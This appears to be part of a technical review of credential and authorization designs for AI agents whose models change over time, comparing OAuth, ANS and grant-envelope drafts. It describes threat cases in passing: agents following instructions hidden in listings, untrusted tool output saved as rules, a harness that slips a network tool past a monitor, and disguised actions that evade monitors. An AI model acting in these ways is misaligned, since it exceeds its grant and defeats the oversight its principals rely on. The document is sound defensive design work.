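The identifier in `sub` is permanent. The platform must keep it when someone renames the agent and must never give it to another agent. The marketplace can use fields such as `roles` to decide what the agent may do. None of the fields in Carleton's example names a model.

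The authorization server must accept an agent it has never seen before, as long as the firm's issuer signed the statement. Authorization still depends on the agent's properties, but the firm can create an agent without first taking any step at the marketplace. It would be strange to require separate approval for an existing agent's new model but not for an entirely new agent.

The statement in Carleton's example lasts five minutes, and the authorization server is not allowed to issue refresh tokens. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. If access tokens last an hour, as in the earlier example, the agent could get one just before its last statement expires and keep its access for at most 65 minutes after that statement was signed. The platform can therefore quickly stop an agent whose new model misbehaves, if it notices the problem in time.

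Carleton presents the proposal as an early, exploratory draft, and many of its sections are unfinished. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the proposal doesn't represent the company's position. The draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf. Other documents are left to cover agents that act for a user and attestation of running software. An agent that spends the firm's money on the firm's behalf would need another mechanism, perhaps the `act` field from OAuth's token exchange standard.

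The administrator approves the platform once, and the marketplace then trusts the platform to vouch for each agent. If the platform also picks the model, the firm gives up much of the control that made tying credentials to its deployment attractive.

### How much control the principal has

The responsibility argument is strongest when the party that bears the consequences of a bad update also decides whether to make it, which is true of only some arrangements.

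| Arrangement | Who decides when the model changes | What protects the principal |
|---|---|---|
| A firm runs its agent on a fixed version | The firm's engineers | The firm's own tests before an update |
| A firm runs its agent on an alias | The provider | Notice from the provider and monitoring by the firm |
| A firm rents an agent from a platform | The platform, unless it lets customers choose | The platform's tests and the firm's ability to leave |
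| A consumer uses a hosted assistant | Usually the assistant's operator | The operator's tests and the consumer's ability to revoke access |

A firm that uses a fixed model version has the strongest claim to control. It can try the new model on sample purchases, switch when it is satisfied, and switch back if the agent starts ordering badly, as long as the provider still offers the old version. The marketplace gains little from second-guessing that decision, since the firm will pay for any mistakes within the cap.

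Even so, approval and updates can come from different people in a firm. The purchasing manager approved the agent, and the engineers replaced its model, possibly to save money. Carleton makes the related point that the person who creates a hosted agent typically lacks the authority to provide its credentials. A firm can deal with this through an internal rule that the manager must agree to updates. Most companies already have rules about who may change a system that spends money, and supporters would say a credential doesn't need to duplicate them.

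When a consumer asks a hosted assistant to buy a birthday present, however, the operator usually chooses the model version, writes the standing instructions and decides when either changes. Calling this "the principal's deployment" is misleading, because the principal only has an account on the operator's deployment. The operator may also save money by switching to a cheaper model, while its customers pay for the model's mistakes.

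NIST also notes that, in consumer settings, a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer, especially if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is looking at ways to give agents credentials bound to their users, but is still at an early stage.

Booth and colleagues limit NIST's planned project to business uses at first, because organizations can keep more control over their agents and see more of what those agents do. They leave outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This is a sensible choice for a first project, but business uses are also where it is easiest to defend the assumption that organizations control their agents. The results may not carry over to a shop dealing with the assistants of millions of customers.

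Supporters reasonably reply that consumers already let email providers and banks replace their software without asking permission each time. The operator of an assistant is usually a known company that can test a new model more thoroughly than a customer could, and the customer can withdraw access. Exact binding would offer little to consumers, who are even less able than the purchasing manager to judge a new version.

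This reply is a convincing reason not to ask the consumer about every update, but a less convincing reason for the shop or bank to ignore the update. If a bank had reliable information about a major model change, it could lower the assistant's spending limit for a week afterward without asking the customer. And if operators make the decisions, the responsibility argument supports naming them in credentials and having them bear some of the losses. The trust domain in an AIMS identifier can show which company runs the agent, while contracts and law determine who pays.

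### The purchasing agent under AIMS

Suppose the firm runs the agent itself, and its engineers change the model's name on day 30. The agent keeps its identifier. When its short-lived credential is due for renewal, the provisioning component checks the server and the program, finds no problem with either and issues a new credential. On day 31, the agent uses this credential to get an access token. The `client_id` and the firm are the same as before, so the marketplace accepts orders for the remaining 3,200 euros.

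If the firm had included the model's name in the posture check, the component could have refused to renew the credential until someone tested the new model, or issued one with a shorter life. Neither would have happened if the provider had pointed an existing alias to a new model.

Uninterrupted service is the right outcome for a firm that ran trial purchases before switching models. But a firm that switched to a cheaper model without testing it also keeps its service, and the marketplace can't distinguish between the two.

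## Credentials that keep a stable identity and record the model separately

Under AIMS, an updated agent can look the same to the marketplace whether or not the firm tested its new model. If the token had a separate field for the model, the marketplace could at least see that the model had changed. Two drafts from 2026 take roughly this approach, giving the agent an identity that survives updates and separately recording the model or the version of the whole agent. Each relying service can then decide how much a change matters.

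### An identifier for each running agent

*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) starts from a problem that Carleton also addresses. When a hosting company runs many agents under one `client_id`, the services they contact can't block one misbehaving agent without blocking the rest. This problem has little to do with updates. *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients*, also by McGuinness, describes a firm that can see its planning agent acted for Alice, but not which running copy did so. The firm doesn't know whether to shut down one copy or all of them.

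McGuinness would therefore have the token name the instance, meaning one particular session, task or running copy of the agent. An attester, often the hosting company's own control system, signs a statement about the instance. The agent presents this statement to the authorization server when it asks for a token. The statement can include four fields about the agent:

| Field | Required? | Contents | Who sees it |
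|---|---|---|---|
| `agent_instance_id` | Yes | An identifier that lasts as long as the instance | The authorization server and the relying service |
| `agent_platform` | No | The software platform that runs the agent | The authorization server, which may pass it on |
| `agent_model` | No | The primary model's identifier and, optionally, its version | The authorization server, which may pass it on |
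| `agent_runtime` | No | Evidence about the environment the agent runs in | The authorization server, which may pass on only a rough summary |

The attester must never give an instance's identifier to another instance, and must not compute it from the agent's key. A hash of the key would be simpler, but platforms routinely change keys, for example when they move an agent to another machine. Each change would make the agent look new and cut it off from its earlier records. An identifier computed from the model would have the same problem at every model update.

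Adapted to the purchasing agent, the main fields of McGuinness's sample token would look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.marketplace.example",
  "sub": "firm-4471",
  "client_id": "purchasing-app",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "exp": 1796083200,
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://attester.firm.example",
    "sub": "https://attester.firm.example/instances/buyer-01",
    "agent_model": { "id": "https://models.example/buyer", "version": "7.3" }
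  }
}
```

The instance's identifier appears as `sub` inside `act`, with the model next to it. The marketplace can attach its order history and rate limits to the identifier and use the model for a separate rule. In McGuinness's example, a project tracker lets Alice's assistant edit issues only if its model is at least version 7. With an older model, the assistant can only read them. Alice's approval covers the client as a whole, so a new model could change what the assistant may do without anyone asking her again.

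### What counts as a change of model

The `agent_model` field describes the primary model in the agent's configuration when the attester signs the statement. The field remains accurate even if the agent sends some of its work to other models or falls back on one when the primary model is unavailable. If the operator changes the primary model, the statement becomes inaccurate, and the attester must issue a new one before the agent can obtain more tokens.

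This is a sensible compromise, because a new token for every model call would be impractical. But McGuinness doesn't say how much of the work a model must do to count as primary. Suppose one model plans the firm's orders and a cheaper one compares the listings and picks the paper. The token could name only the planning model, and the firm could replace the other model without updating the field.

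When an agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent presents its own statement and gets its own token, with the parent agent nested inside the `act` field. In McGuinness's example, the token names the sub-agent's smaller model but not the parent's model, so the marketplace would need earlier records to find out which model delegated the work.

There is also no common list of model identifiers, so the attester and the relying service have to agree on what the names mean. This is easier for one firm and its main supplier than for a marketplace with thousands of customers.

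### How a token can name the wrong model

The rule for refreshing tokens leaves a larger gap. Suppose the attester names model version 7.3 on day 1 and the firm's engineers switch to version 8.0 on day 30.

1. The authorization server stores the first statement's details, including the model it shows in tokens, with the refresh token.
2. The agent refreshes its access token every hour. It can include a new statement, which must come from the same attester and describe the same instance.
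3. If it doesn't include one, the server copies the stored model into the new access token.
4. On day 30, the attester issues a statement naming version 8.0, as McGuinness requires. But the refresh rule doesn't by itself require the agent to present it.
5. On day 31, the agent refreshes without the new statement and receives a token that names version 7.3.

If the refresh token lasts for the full 90 days, the agent could obtain 1,440 hourly tokens after the change, all naming a model it no longer uses. The signatures would be valid, and the marketplace would have no sign that anything was wrong.

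McGuinness acknowledges in the draft's security section that the authorization server can't tell from a request that the attester has failed to report a change, so relying services have to trust the attester to report changes. McGuinness recommends short-lived statements, a new statement at every refresh, and access tokens that are short compared with the time between model updates. If statements last five minutes, as in the example, and access tokens last an hour, an agent could present an old statement just before it expired and get a token that named the old model for at most 65 minutes after the attester signed the statement.

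These are only recommendations. A marketplace that sets spending limits by model should require a new statement at every refresh, because otherwise it may base a limit on a model the agent stopped using weeks earlier.

A refresh token works only with its original key, so an agent that gets a new key must obtain a new grant or exchange another token. Moving an agent to another server can therefore require a new grant, while replacing its model doesn't. McGuinness considered letting the agent keep its refresh token if the attester confirmed that it was the same instance, but rejected this for the sound reason that it would give thieves more ways to use a stolen token.

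### Who vouches for the model

Even a fresh statement is only as reliable as the party that signs it. McGuinness distinguishes three levels of assurance:

- Under platform self-attestation, the company running the agent reports what its own records show.
- Under hardware-rooted attestation, the attester also uses evidence from protected hardware about the environment the agent runs in.
- Under independent attestation, the attester is separate from the platform's operator. A firm might attest to its own agents on a platform it rents, for instance.

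The purchasing agent's statement would probably be self-attested, since the firm runs both the agent and the attester. McGuinness forbids relying services from treating a self-attested model as independently verified. If the firm rented the agent, the firm could act as an independent attester, but it might have to ask the platform which model was running. Hardware evidence about the agent's own environment wouldn't identify the model either if the model ran on a provider's servers.

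The draft has no standard field for the level of assurance. McGuinness left it out because the level is the authorization server's judgment about an attester, and a standard field would make that judgment look like an attested fact. The marketplace can't tell from the model field alone how much to trust that field, so the authorization server has to communicate the level some other way.

The profile is an individual draft. It builds on McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), which another draft has since replaced. In September and October 2026, the OAuth group held a series of meetings about whether its long-standing assumptions still suit software agents. Flanagan cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that discussing a proposal in the group does not make it a standard.

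### Two certificates and a public log

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, draft of April 2026) addresses updates more directly. It describes a supplier whose agent passes a security audit. The supplier then quietly updates the model. The agent's certificate is still valid and its web address still works, but customers are no longer dealing with the software the auditors examined.

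ANS gives each agent two certificates. A server certificate, the kind websites use, covers the agent's domain and stays the same when the software changes. An identity certificate covers a name that includes a version number, such as `ans://v1.0.0.purchasing.firm.example`. If the firm changes the agent's code or configuration, it must register a new version and get a new identity certificate. A private certificate authority issues these identity certificates, because the rules for publicly trusted server certificates don't allow names in this form.

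A registration authority checks that the firm controls the domain, arranges the certificates and records the event in a public log. The log is append-only, so altering or deleting an old entry would break the cryptographic proofs that readers use to check the log. With a billion entries, proving that one of them is in the log takes only about 30 hashes. Each new version's entry points to the version it replaces.

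These fields matter most in an update from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0:

| Field | What it identifies | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| `agentHost` | The agent's domain | Unchanged |
| `providerId` | The party that controls the domain | Unchanged |
| `lei` (optional) | The legal organization | Unchanged |
| `version` | The registered release | 1.1.0 |
| `ansName` | The version and domain together | A new name |
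| `supersedes` | The previous version's record | Points to 1.0.0 |

There is no required field for the model. The firm chooses the version number itself, and a new number could mean a new model, a rewritten prompt or a one-line bug fix. A customer who wants to know about the model has to check any other documents the firm publishes about its agent.

### How reputation survives an update

Courtney and colleagues expect independent scoring services to rate agents using the log and outside information such as disputed transactions. If a service attaches its scores to the domain, the firm can keep its reputation when it updates the agent from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0.

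If someone else takes over the domain, however, the registration authority must revoke the old registration. To catch such changes, the authority checks control of the domain again at every renewal and new version, and a monitoring service watches the domain's registration records. ANS therefore treats the party in charge as more important to reputation than the software, much as supporters of deployment binding do. A scoring service could still give less weight to results from before a major update, since the log records when each version began.

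A customer can also use the log to check whether an audit predates the agent's current version. In the draft's example, an agent advertises an audit report from January 15, 2026, but the current version dates from March 5. The gap may not matter here, because the report is a SOC 2 audit, which covers a company's security controls rather than one release. But with only an ordinary server certificate, the customer wouldn't see the version's date.

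How easily the other party sees the version depends on who starts the connection. When the purchasing agent contacts another registered agent, it presents its identity certificate, which includes the version. The agent it contacts presents only its server certificate, which omits it. In the supplier example, the customer's agent would have to look up the supplier's version in the log or the domain's records. Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking, Bronze, Silver and Gold, and only Gold includes the log. A customer who stops at Silver will have checked the server certificate twice without finding out about the update.

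### The work of registering every change

Without special tools, a developer who fixes one line of code has to generate new keys, request a certificate, wait for the domain check, install the certificate and update the domain's records. Courtney and colleagues provide software that does all this with one command. They aim for a median processing time of less than two minutes and require a registration authority to handle 1,000 registrations an hour. At that rate, the authority could support 336,000 agents that each change every two weeks, but only 24,000 that each change every day.

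ANS handles gradual updates better than Goswami's design, in which the authorization server accepts only the newest hash. Under ANS, old and new versions can both be active while the firm moves traffic from one to the other. To undo an update, the firm registers the old code under a new version number, such as 1.1.1, and revokes the faulty version. The April draft sets no deadline for retiring an old version, but Courtney's *Why the Agent Economy Needs a Digital Passport* describes a grace period of 24 to 72 hours followed by automatic revocation. Courtney works at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and launched an early production version of ANS in October 2025.

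As with automatic registration in Goswami's design, though, registering a version with one command doesn't make anyone test it.

### Changes that nobody declares

The supplier in the motivating example could still update its model without registering a new version. The monitoring service compares the agent's domain records, published description and interface definitions with the log, so every check passes if the supplier leaves those unchanged. Courtney and colleagues accept that the system proves only which version an operator declared and when, and they leave evidence about the running software to future work.

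McGuinness's profile has the same weakness, since the authorization server gets its information about the model only from the attester. An operator can leave the model field unchanged after the model changes, either dishonestly or because it doesn't know its provider has pointed an alias to a different model.

A declaration still has some value. If a supplier secretly updates its agent and a customer later finds out, the log records what the supplier claimed at the time. The customer can use that record in a dispute, and it gives a supplier that cares about its reputation some reason to register its updates. It offers much less protection against a supplier that is unlikely to be caught.

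### Checking the model before important actions

The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group with contributors from companies such as Google, Intel and IBM. Its paper *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity backed by verifiable claims, such as a signature covering its current code and model. Services would check the identity and its claims whenever the agent did something critical. The group's list of threats includes an attacker who swaps an agent's approved model while the agent keeps its credentials.

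For agents that need higher assurance, a signed manifest lists details such as the code's hash and version. A company could require the manifest to name the model as well. A separate system then checks that the agent has loaded that model. If the manifest or the evidence from this check is missing or wrong, the agent immediately loses the ability to take high-impact actions.

The group also wants each agent to have a persistent identity, with its code and model versions recorded throughout its life. A firm could reconcile this with short-lived identities by keeping one permanent entry for the agent in its registry and issuing a new credential to each running copy. This would resemble McGuinness's design, except that a wrong model can stop the agent instead of only being recorded in a field.

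Such a strict rule could block the purchasing agent's larger orders from day 1. The firm calls a model on a provider's servers and never loads it, so it may have no evidence to compare with the manifest. But the group ties its controls to risk, and its sample rule for an invoice agent is less strict. That rule allows payments of up to 5,000 to approved suppliers if the user and agent have the right roles and the risk score is low, and it has no condition on the model.

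### Which services need to know

At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session on what a client identifier identifies. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that standards writers haven't always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. Flanagan adds that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it, and that a service may not need to identify the agent at all.

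The information a service needs from a credential depends on what the service wants to do. To enforce the 5,000-euro cap, the marketplace needs to know which grant an order belongs to, but not which model placed it. To block one faulty instance of an agent, it needs that instance's identifier. It needs to know the model version only if it has a rule about models, perhaps because one version is known to follow instructions hidden in product listings.

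Even then, the authorization server could apply the rule itself. McGuinness lets the server read the model's name and leave it out of the access token. The server could refuse tokens to agents with the faulty version, and the marketplace's ordering system would never receive the model's name. This looks like the better default because it fits the way OAuth already works and only one party has to interpret the model names. It would be less useful to a service that wanted different rules for different actions, such as allowing an untested model to search but not to buy.

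Investigators also need to know the model, but usually only after something has gone wrong. A separate session at the meeting dealt with tracing what agents do, and the IETF agenda included privacy and the difference between logging and auditing. The firm could record the model in its own logs and release the entry if there were a dispute, instead of telling every shop the agent visited.

### What the fields reveal about the user

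McGuinness warns that the fields show relying services which platform and model an agent uses and, over time, how often its operator updates them. The marketplace where the firm buys could learn that one model tends to accept the first price it sees, and show higher prices to agents that use it. An unusual combination of platform, model and version could also make a consumer easier to recognize, much as an unusual browser does.

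The instance identifier is probably a bigger privacy risk. It stays the same in every request and is unique among all the agents that an attester covers, so two services that compare records can tell they dealt with the same agent. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping from their employer. The airline doesn't need to know all of this, but a shared identifier could help someone piece it together from several services' records.

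McGuinness recommends that an instance last only as long as its task or session. Creating a new instance for each order would prevent the purchasing agent from building a 90-day trail across suppliers. It would also reduce the refresh problem, because every instance would start with a new statement about its model. But an instance can't use another's refresh token, so the firm would have to get tokens some other way or ask the manager to approve every order. The marketplace would also have to attach the agent's order history to the firm or its `client_id` instead.

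### The remaining 3,200 euros

The table shows what happens on day 31 if the firm keeps one instance running for the whole 90 days.

| Design | The firm's engineers changed the model | The provider moved an alias |
|---|---|---|
| Instance Profile, new statement at each refresh | Orders continue, and the token can name the new model | Orders continue, and the token probably looks the same |
| Instance Profile, no new statement | Orders continue, and the token names the old model | Orders continue, and the token looks the same |
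| ANS v2 | Orders continue under a new version number, if the firm registers it | Orders continue under the old version number |
| Coalition for Secure AI's strict check | No high-impact orders until someone signs a new manifest | No high-impact orders, if the evidence covers the provider's model |

Orders continue under ANS because its certificates identify the agent, while the firm's authorization is in a separate token. A new version doesn't end the grant unless the marketplace makes that a condition.

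The marketplace learns the most when the engineers change the model and the agent presents a new statement at every refresh. In that case, the token names version 8.0 instead of 7.3 on day 31. The marketplace could then limit the agent to 200 euros a day until it has seen a week of normal orders, but if it has no rule for a version change, it ships the paper. Neither version number shows whether the firm meant its approval to cover the new model.

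## Grants that state which changes they survive

The purchasing manager could settle on day 1 which updates the approval covers by listing them in the grant. The firm might accept tested releases of the same model, limit untested releases to small orders, and require new approval before the agent moves to another company's model.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) develops this idea in the most detail. In its example, a user asks a coding agent to find out why a test is failing. While working, the agent saves untrusted tool output as a rule for later use, replaces a local test program with one that uses the network, and hands the next stage to a sub-agent that releases software. If the grant continues, the changed agent can use authority that the user gave to a much simpler one.

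### A fixed ceiling and a list of tolerated changes

Under their proposal, a grant fixes three things at the start:

- The effect ceiling, B, is the set of all effects the agent may ever cause under the grant. An effect is something that happens outside the agent, such as a changed file or a placed order.
- The initial active authority, P_0, is the part of B that the agent may use right away.
- The transition envelope is the list of kinds of change that the grant survives.

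A monitor outside the agent's control checks every action against the grant. Suppose the purchasing agent's B covers office supply orders of up to 1,000 euros each, and its P_0 covers orders of up to 300 euros. The monitor separately tracks the 5,000-euro total.

The active authority can move during the 90 days. At time t, the agent's software proposes a set of effects, and the monitor keeps only the part inside the ceiling:

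P_t = P_proposed ∩ B

If the software requests a limit of 1,500 euros per order for the agent after a good month, the agent's limit is still at most 1,000 euros. Lowering the limit needs no justification, but raising it requires whatever evidence the grant specifies. Only a new grant can raise B.

An agent may be able to produce that evidence itself, for instance by placing 20 sensible small orders to earn a higher limit. Zhang and Zhang accept this because at worst the agent reaches a ceiling the user has already agreed to. A firm that wants to rely on a lower limit for security needs evidence the agent can't create, such as a sign-off from the accounts department. Zhang and Zhang also recommend that unused authority lapse, since the active limit will otherwise tend to climb to the ceiling and stay there.

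The envelope works independently of these limits. If the monitor detects a change that isn't on the list, it suspends the grant before the next action, even if that action is an order for a 4-euro box of pens. After a switch to another model provider, the agent might be able to do exactly what it could before, but it would not be the agent the user approved. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise recommends that evaluations test whether a grant survives separately from whether the agent's effects stay within bounds.

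*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for robots that keep learning after deployment. The operator freezes a description that includes the robot's purpose, authority and permitted bodies, and a hash of this description serves as the robot's identity. The robot can learn new skills within these limits without asking anyone. New authority, a new body or a new model supplier requires the operator's signature and changes the hash.

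### Why an update can't exceed the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain assumptions, changes to an agent can't extend its effects beyond what the user granted. They call this non-amplification. The proof depends on distinguishing requested effects from realized effects. The requested effects of an action a, written Req(a), are those the monitor has verified that the action requests. The realized effects, Eff(S, a), are those the action causes when the agent and its surroundings are in state S. For example, a call to a price-checking tool might request only a web search but also send the firm's order history to the tool's maker.

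The theorem has four assumptions:

1. Every effect that the grant is meant to control passes through the monitor.
2. An action never causes an effect outside its verified request.
3. All active authority, including any that the agent passes to sub-agents, lies within a ceiling issued by the user.
4. The agent can't control the monitor.

The proof is short. Take any action the monitor allows. By the second assumption, its realized effects are among its requested effects. The monitor allowed the action only because the request fell within the active authority, which in turn lies within the ceiling. So

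Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

This holds for every controlled effect because none can bypass the monitor. The argument doesn't depend on any property of the model, so it still applies after a model update.

This makes the case for spending caps precise, but it depends heavily on its assumptions, and the second is especially demanding. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that is allowed to edit local files and run tests. Its harness loads a network tool without notifying the monitor, and the agent then runs a test whose output goes to an outside server. Because the monitor's information is out of date, it treats this as a local test and allows it. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, so the number of effects outside the ceiling is unlimited.

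Monitors can do better in restricted settings. Qin and colleagues ran 32 attacks that disguised forbidden actions, for example by hiding which file a command would change. A monitor that checked only the names of actions let 75 percent through, while one that traced what each action touched as it ran let none through. The test was small, and Qin and colleagues note that no monitor can determine the effects of every possible program.

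The purchasing agent is easier to monitor because the marketplace carries out the order and knows its price. An agent that can run any command on the firm's computers is much harder to monitor.

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't show that the new agent is acceptable or that it does what the user wants. It doesn't rule out leaks either, because an agent may be allowed both to read a confidential price list and to message a supplier, and by doing both it can disclose the list.

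Approved changes can also combine badly. A software component and a settings edit might together open a network connection that neither would open alone. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and consider it the main problem their model leaves open. Until someone solves it, they would have the monitor recheck the agent's capabilities before each action instead of relying only on the list of permitted changes.

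### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang sort changes into six classes to help decide what belongs in an envelope. The examples here adapt those classes to the purchasing agent.

| Class | Example | Why the approval may be out of date | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model or rewritten instructions | The agent may choose differently | Test again, and continue only if the envelope covers the change |
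| Capability | A new tool or login | The agent may be able to do more | Recalculate its authority, then narrow it or ask |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent that picks suppliers | The manager never evaluated it | Give it only the authority its task needs |
| Task or phase | A move from comparing prices to ordering | Mistakes cost more | Set separate permissions for each phase |
| Trust context | Text from a supplier's page saved as a standing rule | An outsider may influence later orders | Track the source and review before major actions |
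| Enforcement | A change to the spending check or the logs | The safeguard may be weaker | Stop, and require approval from outside the agent |

The classes of change overlap, since a saved rule from a supplier's page also changes how the agent makes decisions. A change of phase is the hardest case for exact binding, because a hash of the configuration stays the same. The model, instructions and tools can all be identical when the agent moves from browsing to spending money.

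### Comparing the familiar policies

Zhang and Zhang also describe existing policies by which changes end the agent's authority.

| Policy | What ends or interrupts the authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full access for a session | No change to the agent | Nothing limits what a changed agent can do |
| Approval of every action | Every action needs a new decision | The user faces the most interruptions |
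| Exact hash | Any changed byte | Many harmless changes stop the agent |
| Tool manifest | A change to the listed tools | It misses changes to instructions, phase, delegation and enforcement |
| Earned autonomy | No set change; good performance raises the limit | There may be no final ceiling |
| Envelope and fixed ceiling | A change outside the envelope | Someone has to choose both |

The last row's weakness comes from the limitations they acknowledge. Zhou's certificate is closest to the tool manifest, although it also names the model.

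The comparison is an argument about design, not an experimental result. Zhang and Zhang propose testing it by running the same tasks through controlled changes and measuring four things:

- Grant persistence: how often the old grant remains in force after a change.
- Unauthorized effects after a change: how often an action goes beyond the effects originally allowed.
- False invalidation: how often a harmless change suspends the grant.
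- Interaction cost: how often the user has to authorize the agent again.

Researchers would need to report all four measures together, because full access for a session would score well on false invalidation and interaction cost just by never stopping the agent. The measures also leave out the quality of permitted purchases, which the purchasing manager cares about. A worse model could buy 3,200 euros' worth of useless toner without causing any unauthorized effects, so a study would have to check purchase quality separately.

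### When a genuine evaluation no longer applies

If an envelope admits only tested models, it has to specify which tests still count after an update. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies. In one example, a trading agent learns from practice trades and updates its own harness from version 17 to version 18, including the skill it uses to place orders. The evaluation of version 17 is still genuine and hasn't expired. But it covered how version 17 placed orders, so it can't by itself justify live trading by version 18, which may well be better but hasn't yet been shown to be.

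The manager's trial purchases from before day 1 are in the same position after the model changes. Shajari offers three responses, which a firm can combine:

- Restrict the agent to simulations, recommendations or orders that a person approves until new evidence arrives.
- Keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies.
- Keep all permissions if the original evaluation explicitly covered this kind of change.

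An evaluator could make the third response possible by testing the purchasing agent with several models in advance and listing them in the results.

Shajari's system recalculates the agent's authority from the principal's ceiling, the current situation, the evidence that still applies and the firm's policy, with no separate test of whether a grant survives. An agent switched to another provider's model could therefore keep its full authority if strong evidence supported that model and the firm's policy didn't forbid the switch. Under Zhang and Zhang's design, the grant would stop if the envelope didn't include a change of provider. That suits a manager who cares which company processes the firm's orders, however well its model performs.

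An old approval can still be waiting in a queue after the agent's authority has been recalculated. Suppose the marketplace approves a 250-euro order at 10:00, a model update reduces the limit to 50 euros at 10:05, and the order comes up for processing at 10:10. Shajari handles this with a counter called the authority epoch, which goes up whenever the agent's authority grows or shrinks. Each approval records the counter's value at the time it is issued. At 10:10, the order's number is out of date, so the marketplace rejects the order and the agent has to request approval again.

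Another counter, the authorization-basis version, covers approvals that are no longer valid even though the agent's general authority hasn't changed. For example, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000 but also needs the compliance department's clearance for a particular $8,000 order. If the department withdraws its clearance, the $10,000 limit and the authority epoch stay the same, but the basis version goes up and the enforcement point rejects the queued order. The prototype doesn't yet include this counter.

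Shajari tested the prototype with an open-source trading program and a simulated broker. Replacing the model reduced the agent's authority, although the paper doesn't give the new limits. In another test, the model stayed the same but the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated. The principal's ceiling stayed at $30,000, but the working limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent could only propose orders. Its authority returned when the market moved back within the evaluated conditions. With the same evidence, a policy that tolerated more risk allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Changing the dashboard's theme had no effect on the agent's authority. An order approved before a cut in authority never reached the broker.

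These results show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules cover every important dependency. Shajari acknowledges that the old authority can stay in force after a change nobody has observed.

### An envelope for the purchasing agent

The manager and the engineers might agree on the following list. Ordinary orders can cost up to 300 euros each, and trial purchases are simulated orders the firm uses to test the agent.

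| Change | What happens to the grant |
|---|---|
| A new release from the same provider passes the trial purchases | Continues at 300 euros per order |
| Engineers edit the instructions, and the agent passes again | Continues at 300 euros per order |
| A new release from the same provider hasn't been tested | Continues at 50 euros per order and 100 euros a day until it passes |
| The provider moves an alias to a new release | Continues with the same reduced limits until it passes |
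| The firm switches to another provider's model | Suspended until the manager approves |
| The agent gains a new tool, such as email | Suspended until the manager approves |
| Someone changes the spending check or the order log | Suspended until the manager approves |
| Any other change | Suspended until someone classifies it |

In Zhang and Zhang's terms, an untested release is inside the envelope, and a separate rule reduces the active authority. Without the daily limit, the untested model could spend the remaining 3,200 euros in 64 orders of 50 euros. If the trial purchases take a week, the limit caps its spending at 700 euros before the results arrive.

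The firm could apply most of this list itself when it renews the agent's short-lived credential. But to enforce the reduced limits, the marketplace would have to accept tokens that carry them. It would also need an up-to-date authority epoch or very short-lived tokens, because an ordinary hourly token could leave the old limit in force for up to an hour.

The alias row works only if somebody notices that the alias has moved; otherwise the agent keeps its 300-euro limit. The firm could repeat the trial purchases every week, whether or not it knows of a change, and catch some models that had become worse at buying supplies. But these trials wouldn't reliably detect a change of model, because different models can give the same answers. Qin and colleagues gave the same 24-item test to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, and got identical answers.

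### Copies that share a budget

The engineers may want to run the old and new models side by side for a week. Both copies fit the envelope, but if each gets a credential to spend the remaining 3,200 euros, together they can spend 6,400. Zhu and Wang's *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) gives a similar example, in which two successors spend 200 units under a grant of 100 although each obeys its own limit. Zhang and Zhang say that their model doesn't solve this problem.

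Zhu and Wang propose keeping a single ledger outside the agents and dividing the unspent authority among the copies. When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger activates the new version and blocks the old one in a single step, so a crash can't leave both running. A firm that returns to an earlier version gets a new ledger entry for only the unspent money. Otherwise, returning to the original model on day 40 could restore the full 5,000 euros. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases.

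Double spending is a risk when each credential carries its own copy of the limit, but a marketplace that keeps one running total for the whole grant already avoids it.

### Who chooses the envelope and classifies the updates

Critics can reasonably object that an envelope replaces one difficult decision with many. Someone has to list the changes a grant survives, and someone has to decide whether each update is on that list.

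Supporters can answer that every credential already reflects a choice about which changes it survives. An ordinary OAuth grant survives all model updates, even if the manager never considered the matter. An explicit list also lets the manager make decisions that don't require technical knowledge, such as whether the agent may use another provider or make large purchases before it has been tested.

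This is a good reply about who should choose the ceiling, but it doesn't ensure that the choice is correct. Zhang and Zhang have no general method for setting the ceiling and leave it to product defaults, company policy or rules for the task. A ceiling that is too high protects very little, and one that is too low interrupts useful work.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) offers a starting point for classifying updates. The paper describes a method for deciding whether test results still support the use of an AI system. Each result comes with a list of the components it depends on, and the response to a change depends on the size of the change and the importance of the component.

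| Importance of the component to the result | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

The trial purchases depend critically on the model, so a minor model update would require a retest and a major one would invalidate the old results. A test showing that the marketplace rejects orders over the cap doesn't depend on the model, so the firm wouldn't have to repeat it.

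Srivastava presents these as illustrative defaults and hasn't tested them. Someone still has to decide whether an update is minor or major. Many small patches can add up to a large change, so Srivastava recommends a cumulative limit. For example, the firm might require new trial purchases after every fifth patch.

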